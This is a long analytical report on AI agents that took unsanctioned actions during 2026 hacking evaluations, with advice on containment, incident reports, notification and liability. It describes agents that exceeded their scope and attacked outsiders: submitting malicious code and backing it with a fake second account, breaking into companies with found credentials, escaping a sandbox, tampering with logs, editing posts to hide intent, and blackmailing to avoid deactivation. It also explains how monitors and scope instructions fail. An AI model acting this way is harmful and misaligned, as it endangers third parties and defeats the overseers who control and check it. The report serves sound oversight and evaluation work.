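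AISI used to grant internet access by default in cyber tests, but a new rule requires staff to justify each decision to grant it. AISI had been slow to reconsider the risk of open access as models improved. The rule makes staff reconsider that risk each time, though it only works if someone is willing to refuse access. AISI is also adding to its cyber ranges the finer network controls it already used elsewhere.

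In July, about three days passed between the first unsanctioned action and the alarm. AISI designed the new monitoring to flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, as saying that "relying on detection alone after the fact of an incident will not be enough."

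Live monitoring is difficult in a hacking test because the agent is supposed to attack something. Irregular found that existing monitors also flag most of the legitimate attacks. Suppose a monitor catches every out-of-scope run but also flags 1% of the others. If one run in 10,000 goes out of scope, 10,000 runs will produce about 100 false alarms and one real one. An evaluator that automatically stops every flagged run will lose only about 1% of its runs. If a person has to review each alarm before the run is stopped, the real attack may continue until someone reviews it.

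An agent is easier to monitor on a closed network, because any attempt to contact an outside machine is out of scope. With open access, the monitor has to distinguish an ordinary download from the start of an attack.

### Solvable tasks and clear limits

As part of the redesign, AISI is adding checks that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route. Anthropic asks outside evaluators to run similar checks, because agents often look for other ways to finish when a target is offline or a task is impossible.

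The simplest check is to run a known solution in the same environment, using only the information in the agent's prompt. In long runs, the evaluator also has to keep checking that the target is still there. Software that ended the run when the target disappeared would probably have prevented the attacks by Anthropic's research model and the early Opus 4.6.

Some tests have no known solution. AISI deliberately built no path through Zero Energy, so there was no intended route to try in advance. An evaluator can still confirm that the target is working and that the prompt describes the right range. But some agents will get stuck on a task like this, and a closed network matters more when the evaluator can't guarantee that a legitimate solution exists.

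The prompt should also tell the agent what is forbidden. Anthropic wants every prompt to state the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. This takes almost no effort and works fairly well. In the replays described earlier, a direct prohibition stopped Opus 4.7 every time, and an instruction not to attack reduced the number of runs in which Mythos 5 continued its attack from 25 out of 25 to three.

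The remaining attack rate, 3 in 25, is 12%. If ten agents reached the same point and each independently had a 12% chance of attacking, the chance of at least one attack would be 72%. The instruction in that experiment was also unusually well placed, in a summary the agent had just received. In an ordinary run, the agent may have read the rules a day earlier, before several compactions. Anthropic's reminder about scope lost more than half its effect after three further steps.

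Evaluators also can't forbid actions they haven't imagined, such as an attack on a stranger's GitHub project. And as the SC Media column points out, a well-written scope doesn't fix a faulty network. Evaluators should therefore write the prohibition, then build the environment as if the agent will ignore it.

### The Australian guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate, the government agency for signals intelligence and cyber security, takes a similar view. In *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November 2026, it cautions against relying solely on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards.

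ASD wrote the guidance mainly for senior leaders, such as chief information security officers, who authorise hacking tests of AI models and manage the risks, but also for the technical teams involved. It focuses on tests in which an agent can run code or access tools, credentials or networks, and on tests with reduced safeguards. It does not cover agents in everyday use.

ASD asks these organisations to:

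- work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access;
- limit the agent's permissions and use short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke;
- test the emergency shutdown, and make sure that operators can isolate systems or stop a test;
- fix vulnerabilities and use the lessons of past incidents in later tests.

It makes sense to address senior leaders. AISI's open connection was a deliberate choice, so somebody with enough authority could have refused it.

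Two days earlier, the Australian government had announced plans for mandatory protections, enforced by a new regulator. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), frontier AI companies would have to maintain security controls at every stage of development and allow independent evaluation of their models. These were still proposals, without draft legislation.

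### Developers, Irregular and the search for a standard

Anthropic paused cyber evaluations of its unreleased models by outside groups and briefly paused its own. It then built a classifier that detects when an agent aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also scanned recent internal tests and found no agent that had broken out of its sandbox software to reach outside resources. Some agents had used misconfigurations, but none of these led to a break-in elsewhere.

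Outside evaluations have since resumed under practices that Anthropic also follows internally. By default, the test environment may connect only to the model, and the evaluator has to verify this before every evaluation. Before the real runs, the evaluator should have the model try to break out of the environment under close supervision and without internet access. Anthropic may allow internet access as an exception, after working out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

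UA.News, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic later cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations of its agents until it is confident that it can control and track them. It moved some evaluations offline and abandoned others. The decision followed misconduct during tasks that involved finding things on the internet, which suggests that tests other than hacking tests also need these precautions.

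Irregular disabled the evaluation with the shared company name, expanded its manual review of agents' actions and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It plans to document each test's set-up more clearly with its customers, which should help prevent another misunderstanding about whether a network is open.

In August, OpenAI promised to review how it assesses outside evaluators' requests for internet access or reduced safeguards. It also promised to bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other developers "in the coming weeks" to strengthen shared practices. No shared standard from those meetings is publicly known, and Irregular's promised white paper on best practice also appears to be unpublished. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* still called for stronger standards across the industry.

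Three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, have come closest to providing one. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), issued on 16 October, sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It calls AI "super intelligence" because of an executive order on official terminology, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

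NIST, NSA and CISA recommend restricting an agent to a strict list of permitted connections and routing them through a monitored gateway, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. After an incident, operators should check that the monitors, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agents. The agencies also tell operators to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", as quoted in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

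The US practices leave a gap for tests with live access, because their definition of a control incident excludes harm that an agent causes when a hostile web page tricks it. The agencies count such actions as instructed. An agent on the open internet constantly reads text by strangers, so an evaluator that connects it should plan for such attacks. In the TechRadar column, an executive at the security company Mitiga adds that the agencies address only the organisations running the agents, although about half of roughly 30 disclosed incidents reached an outside party. Mitiga has a commercial interest, but the agencies' own description of their audience supports the claim about whom they address.

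In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI wrote that it hopes to develop best practice with the industry that could later inform formal standards, and that it does not seek to impose requirements. Earlier, in July, an international network of AI institutes agreed on general advice about evaluations. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) contains that advice but refers readers elsewhere for how to configure sandboxes.

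### A test redesigned to run offline

Suppose one of the invented shipping company's four computers automatically installs updates to a real open-source program, and the agent has open internet access. The agent can download tools and read documentation, but it can also try to reach the flag by getting malicious code into the program's next update, which would endanger everyone else who uses the program.

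To run the test without internet access, the evaluator installs the usual attack tools and puts copies of public software packages and documentation on a server inside the sealed network. The evaluator also replaces the real program with an invented one, which has its own page on an imitation code-sharing site and a maintainer played by a language model. The evaluator then runs a known solution from start to finish and states the test's scope in the prompt.

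It also tests the isolation in practice, since a design that looks sound can still have flaws. The NCSC helped review Zero Energy's security architecture, but the range still had a router error that let agents pose as internal machines. A similar error at the outer edge of a range could let agents reach the internet.

The evaluator can use a few trial runs to find what the copy lacks. In each run, they record every request that the internal server can't fulfil, then add to the copy whatever an ordinary attacker could have downloaded. They repeat this until few requests fail.

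The attack through the maintainer has two parts, which the evaluator can measure separately:

P(flag by this route) = P(maintainer accepts the code) × P(agent reaches the flag, once he has)

For the second part, the evaluator starts some runs with the malicious update already installed. If the agent gets the flag in 60% of them, its long-run success rate by this route should be at most about 60%, however persuasive the agent is. A closed test can therefore give both an upper and a lower estimate for a dangerous step. If the simulated maintainer accepts the code in 20% of runs, the combined estimate is 20% of 60%, or 12%.

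The 20% figure is the weak one because a language model may be easier or harder to fool than a person, and this is the redesign's main drawback. The agent also no longer has to get past a real site's checks on automated sign-ups, and it can't use tools or security flaws published after the evaluator made the copy.

Connecting an artificial company to the internet would leave other shortcomings in place. AISI acknowledged that Zero Energy had no real users, no cloud identity services and none of the clutter that builds up in an old network. If a developer needs to know how well its model can deceive people, an evaluator can study that separately, with volunteers who have agreed to receive deceptive messages.

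## What should an evaluator's report say?

OpenAI's agents got out of their closed test through a flaw that nobody knew about, so even careful evaluators may have to explain what their agents did to people outside the test. No existing standard fully covers such a report. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), general advice that AI institutes agreed in July, mostly covers automated capability tests and leaves out tests of agents, tests of propensity and the interpretation of results. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has drafted practices for analysing and reporting results, but only for automated benchmarks. CAISI expects to cover other kinds of evaluation later.

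Until then, evaluators can borrow from accident investigation and from standards for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities.

### Causes, and the records that reveal them

Aviation investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) applies this idea to AI agents and separates three kinds of cause. *System factors* are features of the agent that stay the same across tasks, such as its training and its scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). *Contextual factors* are specific to a task, and include its wording, the available tools and the information the agent comes across. *Cognitive errors* are faults in what the agent notices, understands, decides or carries out.

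AISI's July case has plausible examples of all three:

| Kind of cause | Possible example | Records that would help to check it |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | Compaction turned a guess about the two developers into a label | Logs from the scaffolding, with each summary and the text it replaced |
| Contextual factor | A faulty prompt made the task look impossible | The exact prompt for each run |
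| Cognitive error | The agent took a matching word as a sign that a stranger's project belonged to the exercise | The agent's written reasoning, its actions and the replies |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe observable flaws in an agent's output or behaviour, so the word doesn't commit an investigator to any view about machine minds. They also warn that an agent's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action.

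They ask for activity logs, documentation of the system, and information about the tools. The logs should cover every component of the system, because a filter or a summariser can change what the model sees. The public report should include redacted logs, the exact model and system version, and a description of each tool. Developers should keep the complete logs and a history of changes to the system for investigators, who may also need access to the same version of the model to reconstruct what happened.

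All this depends on someone having kept records. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. After its incident, AISI could search 40,000 older transcripts only because it had kept them.

The three categories have no obvious place for the evaluator's own decisions, although the aviation scheme that partly inspired them includes organisational influences and poor supervision. An evaluator should report its decisions as causes in their own right, as AISI did with its choice to leave internet access open.

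### What carries over from reporting standards

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to write *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the most detailed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities. It covers benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge. A developer's report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each of its 28 criteria. The points are only for reporting, so a report on a badly designed test can still score well if it tells readers enough to see what was wrong with the test. Giving readers that much information is a sensible aim for an incident report too, because its writers have to describe their own mistakes.

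Many of the criteria carry over with little change. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state which version of the model they tested, which safeguards were active, what tools and prompts the model had, and how many times they ran the test. Developers should also give results under alternative conditions, or say that they tried none. All of this has to be in one document. AISI split its account between a post and a technical report, so someone who reads only the post learns that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions but not what they were.

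Other criteria need adapting for propensity tests. For a capability test, McCaslin and colleagues recommend reporting the highest score as well as the average, because one dangerous answer may matter a great deal. The worst run in a propensity test also deserves attention, but it doesn't show how often the model behaves that way.

Under the standard, evaluators should also include a human comparison where feasible. Here, an evaluator could show the agent's prompt to several professional security testers and ask which of the 19 actions they would have considered permitted. This would be cheap and would help settle whether the agents broke clear limits or exploited vague ones.

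NIST's *New Report*, from CAISI, warns that common ways of analysing benchmarks may rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different kinds of performance or measure uncertainty badly. An evaluator could make all three mistakes with "10 in 122" by assuming the runs are independent, treating a capability test as a propensity test, and reporting the result as a precise rate.

### The criticism of research on scheming

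A year before AISI's incident, its researchers published a severe critique of how others report alarming behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on *scheming*, or "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals", with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

In the most famous anecdote from those years, a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". Researchers collected anecdotes like this without asking how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the right signs. Funding for the field collapsed after he published.

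Summerfield and colleagues argue that many claims in the scheming literature rest on anecdotes, that many studies have no control condition, and that researchers often have no clear theory of what would count as scheming. They say researchers also exaggerate their findings, partly by using mentalistic language, which attributes beliefs and intentions to a model without enough evidence.

One of their examples is the well-known story in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, supposedly tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, and lied to him about being blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and done the browsing for the model. The prompts and transcript are not public, so outsiders can't check whether the researcher gave it other hints.

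Researchers who study scheming replied that a demonstration can be useful without measuring how common a behaviour is. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes Aengus Lynch, who led an Anthropic study in which models blackmailed a fictional employee to avoid deactivation. He and his colleagues had removed the model's harmless options one by one to show people what the risk looks like, though the model could still have accepted being replaced. His co-author Evan Hubinger said they had been open about this stress-testing, and that researchers weren't necessarily to blame when others misread the results. Another co-author, Sören Mindermann, thought the field needed both rigorous experiments and faster exploration, because models change so quickly.

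José Orallo, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, told Transformer that when researchers find a prompt that produces bad behaviour, they should also ask how likely the behaviour is, what makes it more likely and what mechanism is behind it.

Both sides have a point, because they are mostly defending different claims. One well-documented case can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how common it is. Even then, the record has to rule out human help. The TaskRabbit story fails this test as an example of an AI independently thinking of hiring a person.

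A single case may also be a fluke. Summerfield and colleagues compare it to a tennis player wrongly calling one ball out, which could be cheating or a mistake. Replays make a fluke less likely in AISI's case, because Mythos 5 repeatedly continued the attack from the same point.

### AISI's incident report by AISI's own standard

AISI handles anecdotes fairly well. It reviewed all 122 runs, published that total alongside the ten affected runs, and warned that it had seen only a few events under very specific conditions. The case is also a much better demonstration than the TaskRabbit story because nobody had suggested contacting the maintainer.

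The report is weakest on controls. Under the heading "Why this happened", AISI lists factors that contributed to the behaviour, but it doesn't compare runs with a given factor to runs without it. The obvious comparison was between faulty and correct prompts. Proper experiments would have taken longer than the week between the alarm and the post, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that early publication is sometimes worth a loss of rigour. AISI and Anthropic ran the controlled experiments in the autumn.

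AISI describes deception inconsistently. In one place it refers cautiously to "potentially deceptive behaviours". In another it says that "goal-directed deception" occurred, and that such deception had been largely theoretical until recently. It never defines "deception", so readers have to work out which parts of the claim depend on what the agent believed about its targets.

AISI was generally careful not to exaggerate. It said plainly that no model had escaped its sandbox, and it asked readers to interpret the incident with "caution and nuance". Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* included that request. But in reporting AISI's account faithfully, the article also repeated AISI's overstatement that the agents in all ten runs had targeted real people and organisations.

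### What to include

The list below is a synthesis. It combines the advice of Ezell and colleagues and McCaslin and colleagues with the criticism by Summerfield and colleagues and with gaps in the 2026 disclosures. No standards body has adopted it. An evaluator should report:

- The exact version of each model, whether customers can get the same version, and which safeguards were active. In its summary of the results, AISI mentions disabled classifiers only beside GPT-5.6 Sol's name. A hurried reader could conclude that Mythos 5 had its classifiers on. Google did not say which Gemini model had broken into three companies, so its customers couldn't tell whether they were using it.
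- The full instructions, including the scope, what the evaluator told the agent about the internet, and how the agent could give up. Without them, readers can't rule out that the agent simply did as it was told.
- The access the agent had, whether the evaluator intended it, and any barrier that the agent had to defeat. A model that walks through an open door has shown less than one that picks the lock.
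- The number of runs for every model, how long they lasted and why they ended. This should include the models that did nothing wrong, because a clean record means little after only a few short runs.
- The unit of counting, with a list that assigns each action to a run. AISI's post attributes the 19 actions "primarily" to a single line of activity by one agent, but the commenter on Schneier's post placed only seven of them in the most serious run. Readers of the post can't tell whether the two were counting differently.
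- Faults in the task, with separate results for faulty and correct runs. AISI could have done this with four numbers: the affected and unaffected runs with a faulty prompt, and the same for runs with a correct one.
- The dates on which the behaviour began, somebody noticed it, and it stopped. Civil Service World wrote of a "28 July challenge", but that was the date of the alarm, about three days after the behaviour began.
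- The harm done, the harm attempted, and whatever prevented the rest. The OECD definitions that Ezell and colleagues use distinguish an incident, which leads to harm, from a hazard, which plausibly could. The malicious pull request was at least a hazard, and a report limited to actual harm might omit it. AISI handled this well by explaining that the outcome had depended on alert people.
- How the evaluator searched for other cases, and what the search probably missed. If a language model sorted the transcripts, people should have checked a representative sample of its judgements, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends for automated scoring.
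- Other explanations, and what evidence would count against each. For the July case, these include a faulty task, a habit learned from hacking exercises, and indifference to outsiders. If the people who studied the evidence disagreed, the evaluator should say so.
- What the finding does not show about products in ordinary use. AISI wrote that there was "no clear indication" of similar activity outside tests, but not who had looked for it or where. An evaluator can search its own transcripts, but it normally can't see what a developer's customers are doing.

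Most of these items take only a few sentences, and an evaluator that has investigated properly will already have the information. If it doesn't yet know something, such as how many runs had a faulty prompt, it can say so and publish the answer later.

### Describing what the agent believed

It took months of experiments to narrow down what Mythos 5 had taken its targets to be. An evaluator usually has to publish sooner, and the safest approach is to report four things separately: what the agent did, what evidence it had about the target, what it wrote about the target, and how confident the evaluator is about what the agent believed. For the July case, an evaluator with the later results could write:

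> The agent wrote to two software developers under invented names and sent them files, two of which were malicious. It had researched both developers. Its only evidence connecting them with the exercise was a matching word and an email provider that appeared in its network records. It called the developers "personas" in its notes, although it had also written that GitHub was probably real. We have low confidence in any account of what it believed about them at the time. An honest mistake seems unlikely to fully explain its actions, because the model continued the attack in replays where its notes said the maintainer was real.

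A reader who distrusts written reasoning can ignore the sentence about the agent's notes and still learn what happened. If the evaluator later revises its judgement about what the agent believed, as Anthropic did in September, the rest of the account can stay as it is.

Evaluators can still use some verbs that suggest a purpose. "The agent tried to get its code accepted" is a fair summary of more than a day of work towards that result. Summerfield and colleagues accept that such language is often hard to avoid, but ask researchers to be careful where the evidence doesn't support what a word implies.

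### "Deceived", "knew", "escaped" and "rogue"

Summerfield and colleagues define deception as misleading somebody with false information while privately keeping an accurate picture of the truth. The agent's use of a second GitHub account meets most of this definition, because the agent's own record showed that it controlled both accounts, whatever it believed about the maintainer. But the maintainer rejected the code, so "tried to deceive" is more accurate than "deceived". An evaluator who wants to leave open whether the agent believed its audience were real people can write that the agent "posted a false review designed to look independent".

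Small changes in wording can also alter what the agent appears to have done. One press report listed by the AI Incident Database says that an agent created fake identities "to gain unauthorized access to secure systems", which sounds as if the identities worked like stolen passwords. In AISI's account, the agent used them to pressure a maintainer to approve malicious code. Scientific American kept the qualifier "potentially" when it quoted AISI's phrase "potentially deceptive behaviours".

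"Knew" is harder to justify because it implies that the agent had the right belief when it acted. Summerfield and colleagues criticise a paper for claiming that models "often know when they are being evaluated". Its researchers had shown models transcripts and asked whether each came from a test. Being able to sort transcripts doesn't show that a model recognises its own situation. Mythos 5 acknowledged the harm and carried out the attack in separate trials, so it would be a similar mistake to write that it knew it was harming a real person.

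An agent has "escaped" if it got past a barrier meant to contain it. OpenAI's agents did this, but AISI's did not. Engadget's headline said Gemini had "escaped its testing environment", but the internet connection was open by mistake. In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found during the task, which is a borderline case. A short description of the route is better than either label in such a case.

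"Rogue" suggests an agent that has abandoned its instructions and is pursuing its own goals. AISI says its agents acted as they did to complete the task they were given. Schneier put "Going Rogue" in his headline, even though he concluded that the models had exploited loopholes in their instructions. Another headline in the AI Incident Database list refers to "the latest rogue AI incidents", but the article opens with the more accurate "unintended and unwanted hacks".

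The word fits OpenAI's agents somewhat better, since they coordinated through a forbidden channel and tampered with logs, but readers learn more from those two facts than from the label. The AI Incident Database gave AISI's case an accurate headline, which says that the agents "Reportedly Took Unsanctioned Actions on the Live Internet".

### Rewriting a headline

Suppose a newspaper reports that "AI went rogue in 10 of 122 tests". The numbers are correct, but almost everything else is misleading. "AI" hides the fact that five of the seven models had no recorded unsanctioned actions. The 122 "tests" were repeated runs of one exercise on two networks. The headline also makes ten in 122 look like a general rate, and leaves out the conditions that made the behaviour possible. An accurate paragraph would be longer:

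> In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven AI models. It gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking. In ten runs, agents took actions on the live internet that the institute had not intended. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious run, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used a second account to vouch for it. The project's maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no real-world harm. It is unclear whether the agent believed the maintainer was a real person. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible, and some agents used an account that another agent had left online, so the result doesn't show how often these models would act this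 way elsewhere. The public also cannot buy the models in the configuration tested.

A headline can't fit all this, but it can avoid the worst errors. "AI agents broke the bounds of a UK hacking test in 10 of 122 runs" is only a little longer than the original. If an evaluator puts a paragraph like this at the top of its report, journalists will have something accurate to copy.

### How much of the transcript to publish

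The TaskRabbit story shows why readers want transcripts. Without a transcript, they have to trust the researcher's choice of details. Even a published extract may not be enough. In the sample from AISI's technical report that Willison reproduced, the plan to delay the second account's comment is the clearest evidence of intent, but it appears only as a summary, which involves interpretation. Evaluators should quote the sentences that bear most directly on intent, or explain who or what summarised them and why the original wording is unavailable.

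Publishing everything would harm people who never agreed to take part. The transcripts may contain private messages, login details and, in the case of Opus 4.7, data about a real company's users. Removing names does not always hide who people are. AISI replaced the names in its sample with labels such as "PERSON_C", but SC Media still identified the man who had warned about the malicious code. Much of the episode took place on public web pages, where readers can find an author by searching for an exact quotation. Evaluators should therefore paraphrase what bystanders wrote and quote only the agent exactly.

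A full transcript could also help imitators. Criminals already know that a second account can vouch for the first, so describing that trick gives away very little. But working malicious code, the text of a successful prompt injection or the details of a flaw that hasn't been fixed could save an attacker significant effort. Evaluators should remove those parts and say what kind of material they removed. They will seldom need to remove the prompt or the scope.

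Another reason to hold some material back is that a complete transcript of a cyber range may reveal how to solve it, and a model trained on that transcript would score higher than its abilities warrant. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping benchmark questions or answers private for this reason.

McCaslin and colleagues offer a practical compromise, in which the developer leaves sensitive details out of the public report, gives them to an independent body, and publishes a statement from that body. When the report describes an incident, the independent body should confirm that the extracts represent the run fairly, that the redactions don't hide any prompting by staff, and that the published counts match the logs. AISI and Anthropic usefully checked each other's work, but neither was independent in this sense, because AISI had run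 the test and Anthropic had trained the model.

The choice of extracts matters as much as the redactions. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to say whether a sample question is representative of the whole test. An evaluator could similarly publish the part of each affected run in which the agent ran out of intended methods and chose an outside one, alongside a comparable part of a run in which the agent got stuck but stayed in scope. Some redactions can be temporary. Once the owner of a flawed system has repaired it, the evaluator can often release the passages withheld to protect it.

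## Who should be told, how soon, and who checks the evaluator?

Writing a full report takes days or weeks, and some of the people affected can't wait that long. A security vendor whose login details an agent has copied needs to change them at once, even if the evaluator doesn't yet know why the agent took them.

### The order of notification

Evaluators should normally notify the agent's victims first, because victims often don't know they were attacked. They need to know when the attack happened, which systems the agent reached, what it copied, changed or left behind, and where any copied data is now. An evaluator can tell them all this long before it understands the cause.

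People the agent lied to need to be told what really happened. Carrier Management (2026), carrying a Reuters interview, reports that Sinan Can Demir, the student who warned that the pull request on GitHub contained malware, began to wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person after two accounts contradicted him in detail. He asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to check his suspicions, and he thought he had been arguing with a human until AISI contacted him. Someone in his position needs to hear that the accounts belonged to a machine and that he was right. Because he made the accusation in public, other readers of the page should be told too, since deleting the agent's posts doesn't inform them.

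The evaluator should tell the platform on the same day, and sometimes before telling the victims, because the platform can suspend accounts, remove code and contact users whose addresses the evaluator doesn't have. GitHub suspended the false accounts in AISI's case. Anthropic gave the team that runs PyPI the technical details needed to recognise traces of the malicious package.

The model's developer needs the exact model version and the transcript so it can look for the same behaviour in other tests and in its customers' use of the model. It shouldn't be able to veto the other notices, because it has an interest in how they describe its model. When a developer runs the test itself, it should notify the contractor that built the environment. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, the same day it notified the three organisations its models had attacked.

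AISI briefed the authorities, including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, on the day of the alarm, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. A national cyber agency may recognise the same attack elsewhere and may reach a victim who ignores a stranger's email. Anthropic had still not reached one of the three organisations affected in its case when it published. Early notice can also keep the police from looking for a criminal when there isn't one. Hugging Face reported its intrusion to law enforcement, according to a comparison of the summer's disclosures by the US law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

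Other evaluators need to know about the fault, especially if they use the same supplier, but they don't need the victims' names. The public can wait until the victims have had a chance to secure their systems, though one unreachable victim shouldn't delay the whole disclosure. Anthropic handled this sensibly in July by publishing without names. In October, it disclosed that its agents had tried to break into or interfere with US government websites. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, the company had by then notified the agencies and briefed the White House, and it withheld the agencies' names at their request to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. An evaluator can usually leave out such details and still publish most of what it found.

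### How long the notices took

| Case | Began | Discovered | Affected parties told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber ranges | 25 July | 28 July | By 4 August | 4 August |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April, for the earliest | 24 July | 27 July, except one not yet reached | 30 July |
| Anthropic's early Opus 4.6 | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July | By Hugging Face, before 16 July or on that day | Hugging Face found it itself | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |

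The delay before discovery and the delay after it have different causes. Anthropic took at least 12 weeks to discover the earliest of its first three incidents, but then told the victims within three days and the public within six. Better monitoring would have helped those victims far more than a faster press release. The three-day delay still deserves some criticism, because Anthropic identified the incidents on a Friday and didn't notify the victims until Monday, even though one of its models had used a company's stolen credentials to enter that company's systems. Confirming who the victims were may have taken some of that time.

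AISI published a week after the alarm. It told GitHub and contacted other affected parties during that week but hasn't published the date of each notice, so outsiders can't tell whether the maintainer heard on the first day or the sixth. Evaluators should publish the date they notified each party.

OpenAI was much slower in a case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. One of its agents reached files on a Medicare portal on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event and between 10 and 40 days after finding out. Until then, the government couldn't check what the agent had seen or warn anyone whose information was in the files. These dates don't show whether the agent was in a test, in training or doing ordinary work, so the case is useful here only for comparing notification times, but the government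 needed the warning equally in all three situations.

Sometimes a late notice does no damage. An Anthropic model sent a false murder tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July, and it went undetected for more than two months. Engadget reports that the department's system had flagged the tip as spam, so nobody investigated it. If a detective had taken it seriously, an early call from Anthropic could have saved weeks of work.

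### What the law requires

The EU, California and New York all have rules on reporting serious AI incidents, and all of them apply to the company that makes the model.

| Rules | Who must report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers of the most capable models that have signed the code | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment |
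| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | 72 hours |

The voluntary EU code spells out a legal duty under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which requires every provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Under the code, the deadline runs from the moment the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, no matter who was running it, so a call from AISI could start the deadline for Anthropic. The harm still has to be serious enough. The break-ins at real companies come closest to the five-day category, while a rejected pull request probably falls outside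 all four categories. It is less clear how the duty applies to a research model that nobody outside the company can use, such as the one mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

California's threshold is higher. Its law defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, but it counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. AISI's agent doesn't meet this definition because it deceived strangers on GitHub, not its developer. OpenAI's agents come much closer, because they tried to tamper with logs during a test of hacking,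 which wasn't designed to elicit deception. It is arguable whether that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Here too, a developer's duty covers its models no matter who tests them. Evaluators that haven't trained a frontier model, including AISI and Irregular, have no duty to report under any of the three. Such evaluators can still report voluntarily in California, where the reporting channel is open to the public.

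None of these rules would have helped the victims much. The reports go to governments, and the deadlines start only when somebody notices the incident, so the rules would not have shortened the months before Anthropic looked. Data protection law may help more. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that controls personal data generally has 72 hours to report a breach after becoming aware of it. If an agent copies the email addresses of a European company's users, the evaluator's notice may start that 72-hour period, which is a good reason to include enough detail for the company to act on.

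### Liability for what an agent does

Lowenstein Sandler thinks breach of contract may be the most immediate legal issue in AISI's case, because GitHub confirmed that the agents had violated its terms of service. The firm thinks the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and state computer trespass laws may be relevant to Anthropic's and OpenAI's cases, in which agents got into other organisations' systems. Other legal issues it lists are the use of false identities to persuade a person to run or approve code, and the effects of malicious software on people further down the supply chain.

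The main difficulty in applying computer-misuse law is intent. The central offence in the US act is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 similarly requires that a person intend to gain access and know that it is unauthorised. Nobody can prosecute a model, so a court would have to ask what the people running it intended and knew. Staff would have a good defence if they told an agent to attack an invented company and believed that the network was closed. Their defence would be weaker if they knowingly left the network open, particularly after a previous incident, although even then they may not have intended an attack on a third party.

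Civil claims for negligence don't require intent, so they may suit a victim better. They depend largely on whether the harm was foreseeable and whether the evaluator took reasonable care. The disclosures of summer 2026 make it harder for later evaluators to call such an attack unforeseeable. Lowenstein Sandler expects that what the agent understood about its targets could affect how investigators judge foreseeability and supervision, but warns that the agent's understanding does not by itself settle any legal question about intent.

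A claim also needs evidence, and in AISI's case the agent had edited its own public posts to look harmless. Lowenstein Sandler therefore suggests considering logs that an agent cannot alter. As a test, it proposes that an organisation pick one important agent task and try to reconstruct from records alone what the agent was told, what it used, whom it contacted and which actions needed approval. It also asks which records would still exist after 90 days. The earliest incident in Anthropic's July disclosure was between 85 and 114 days old when the company found it, so deleting records after 90 days might have destroyed the evidence.

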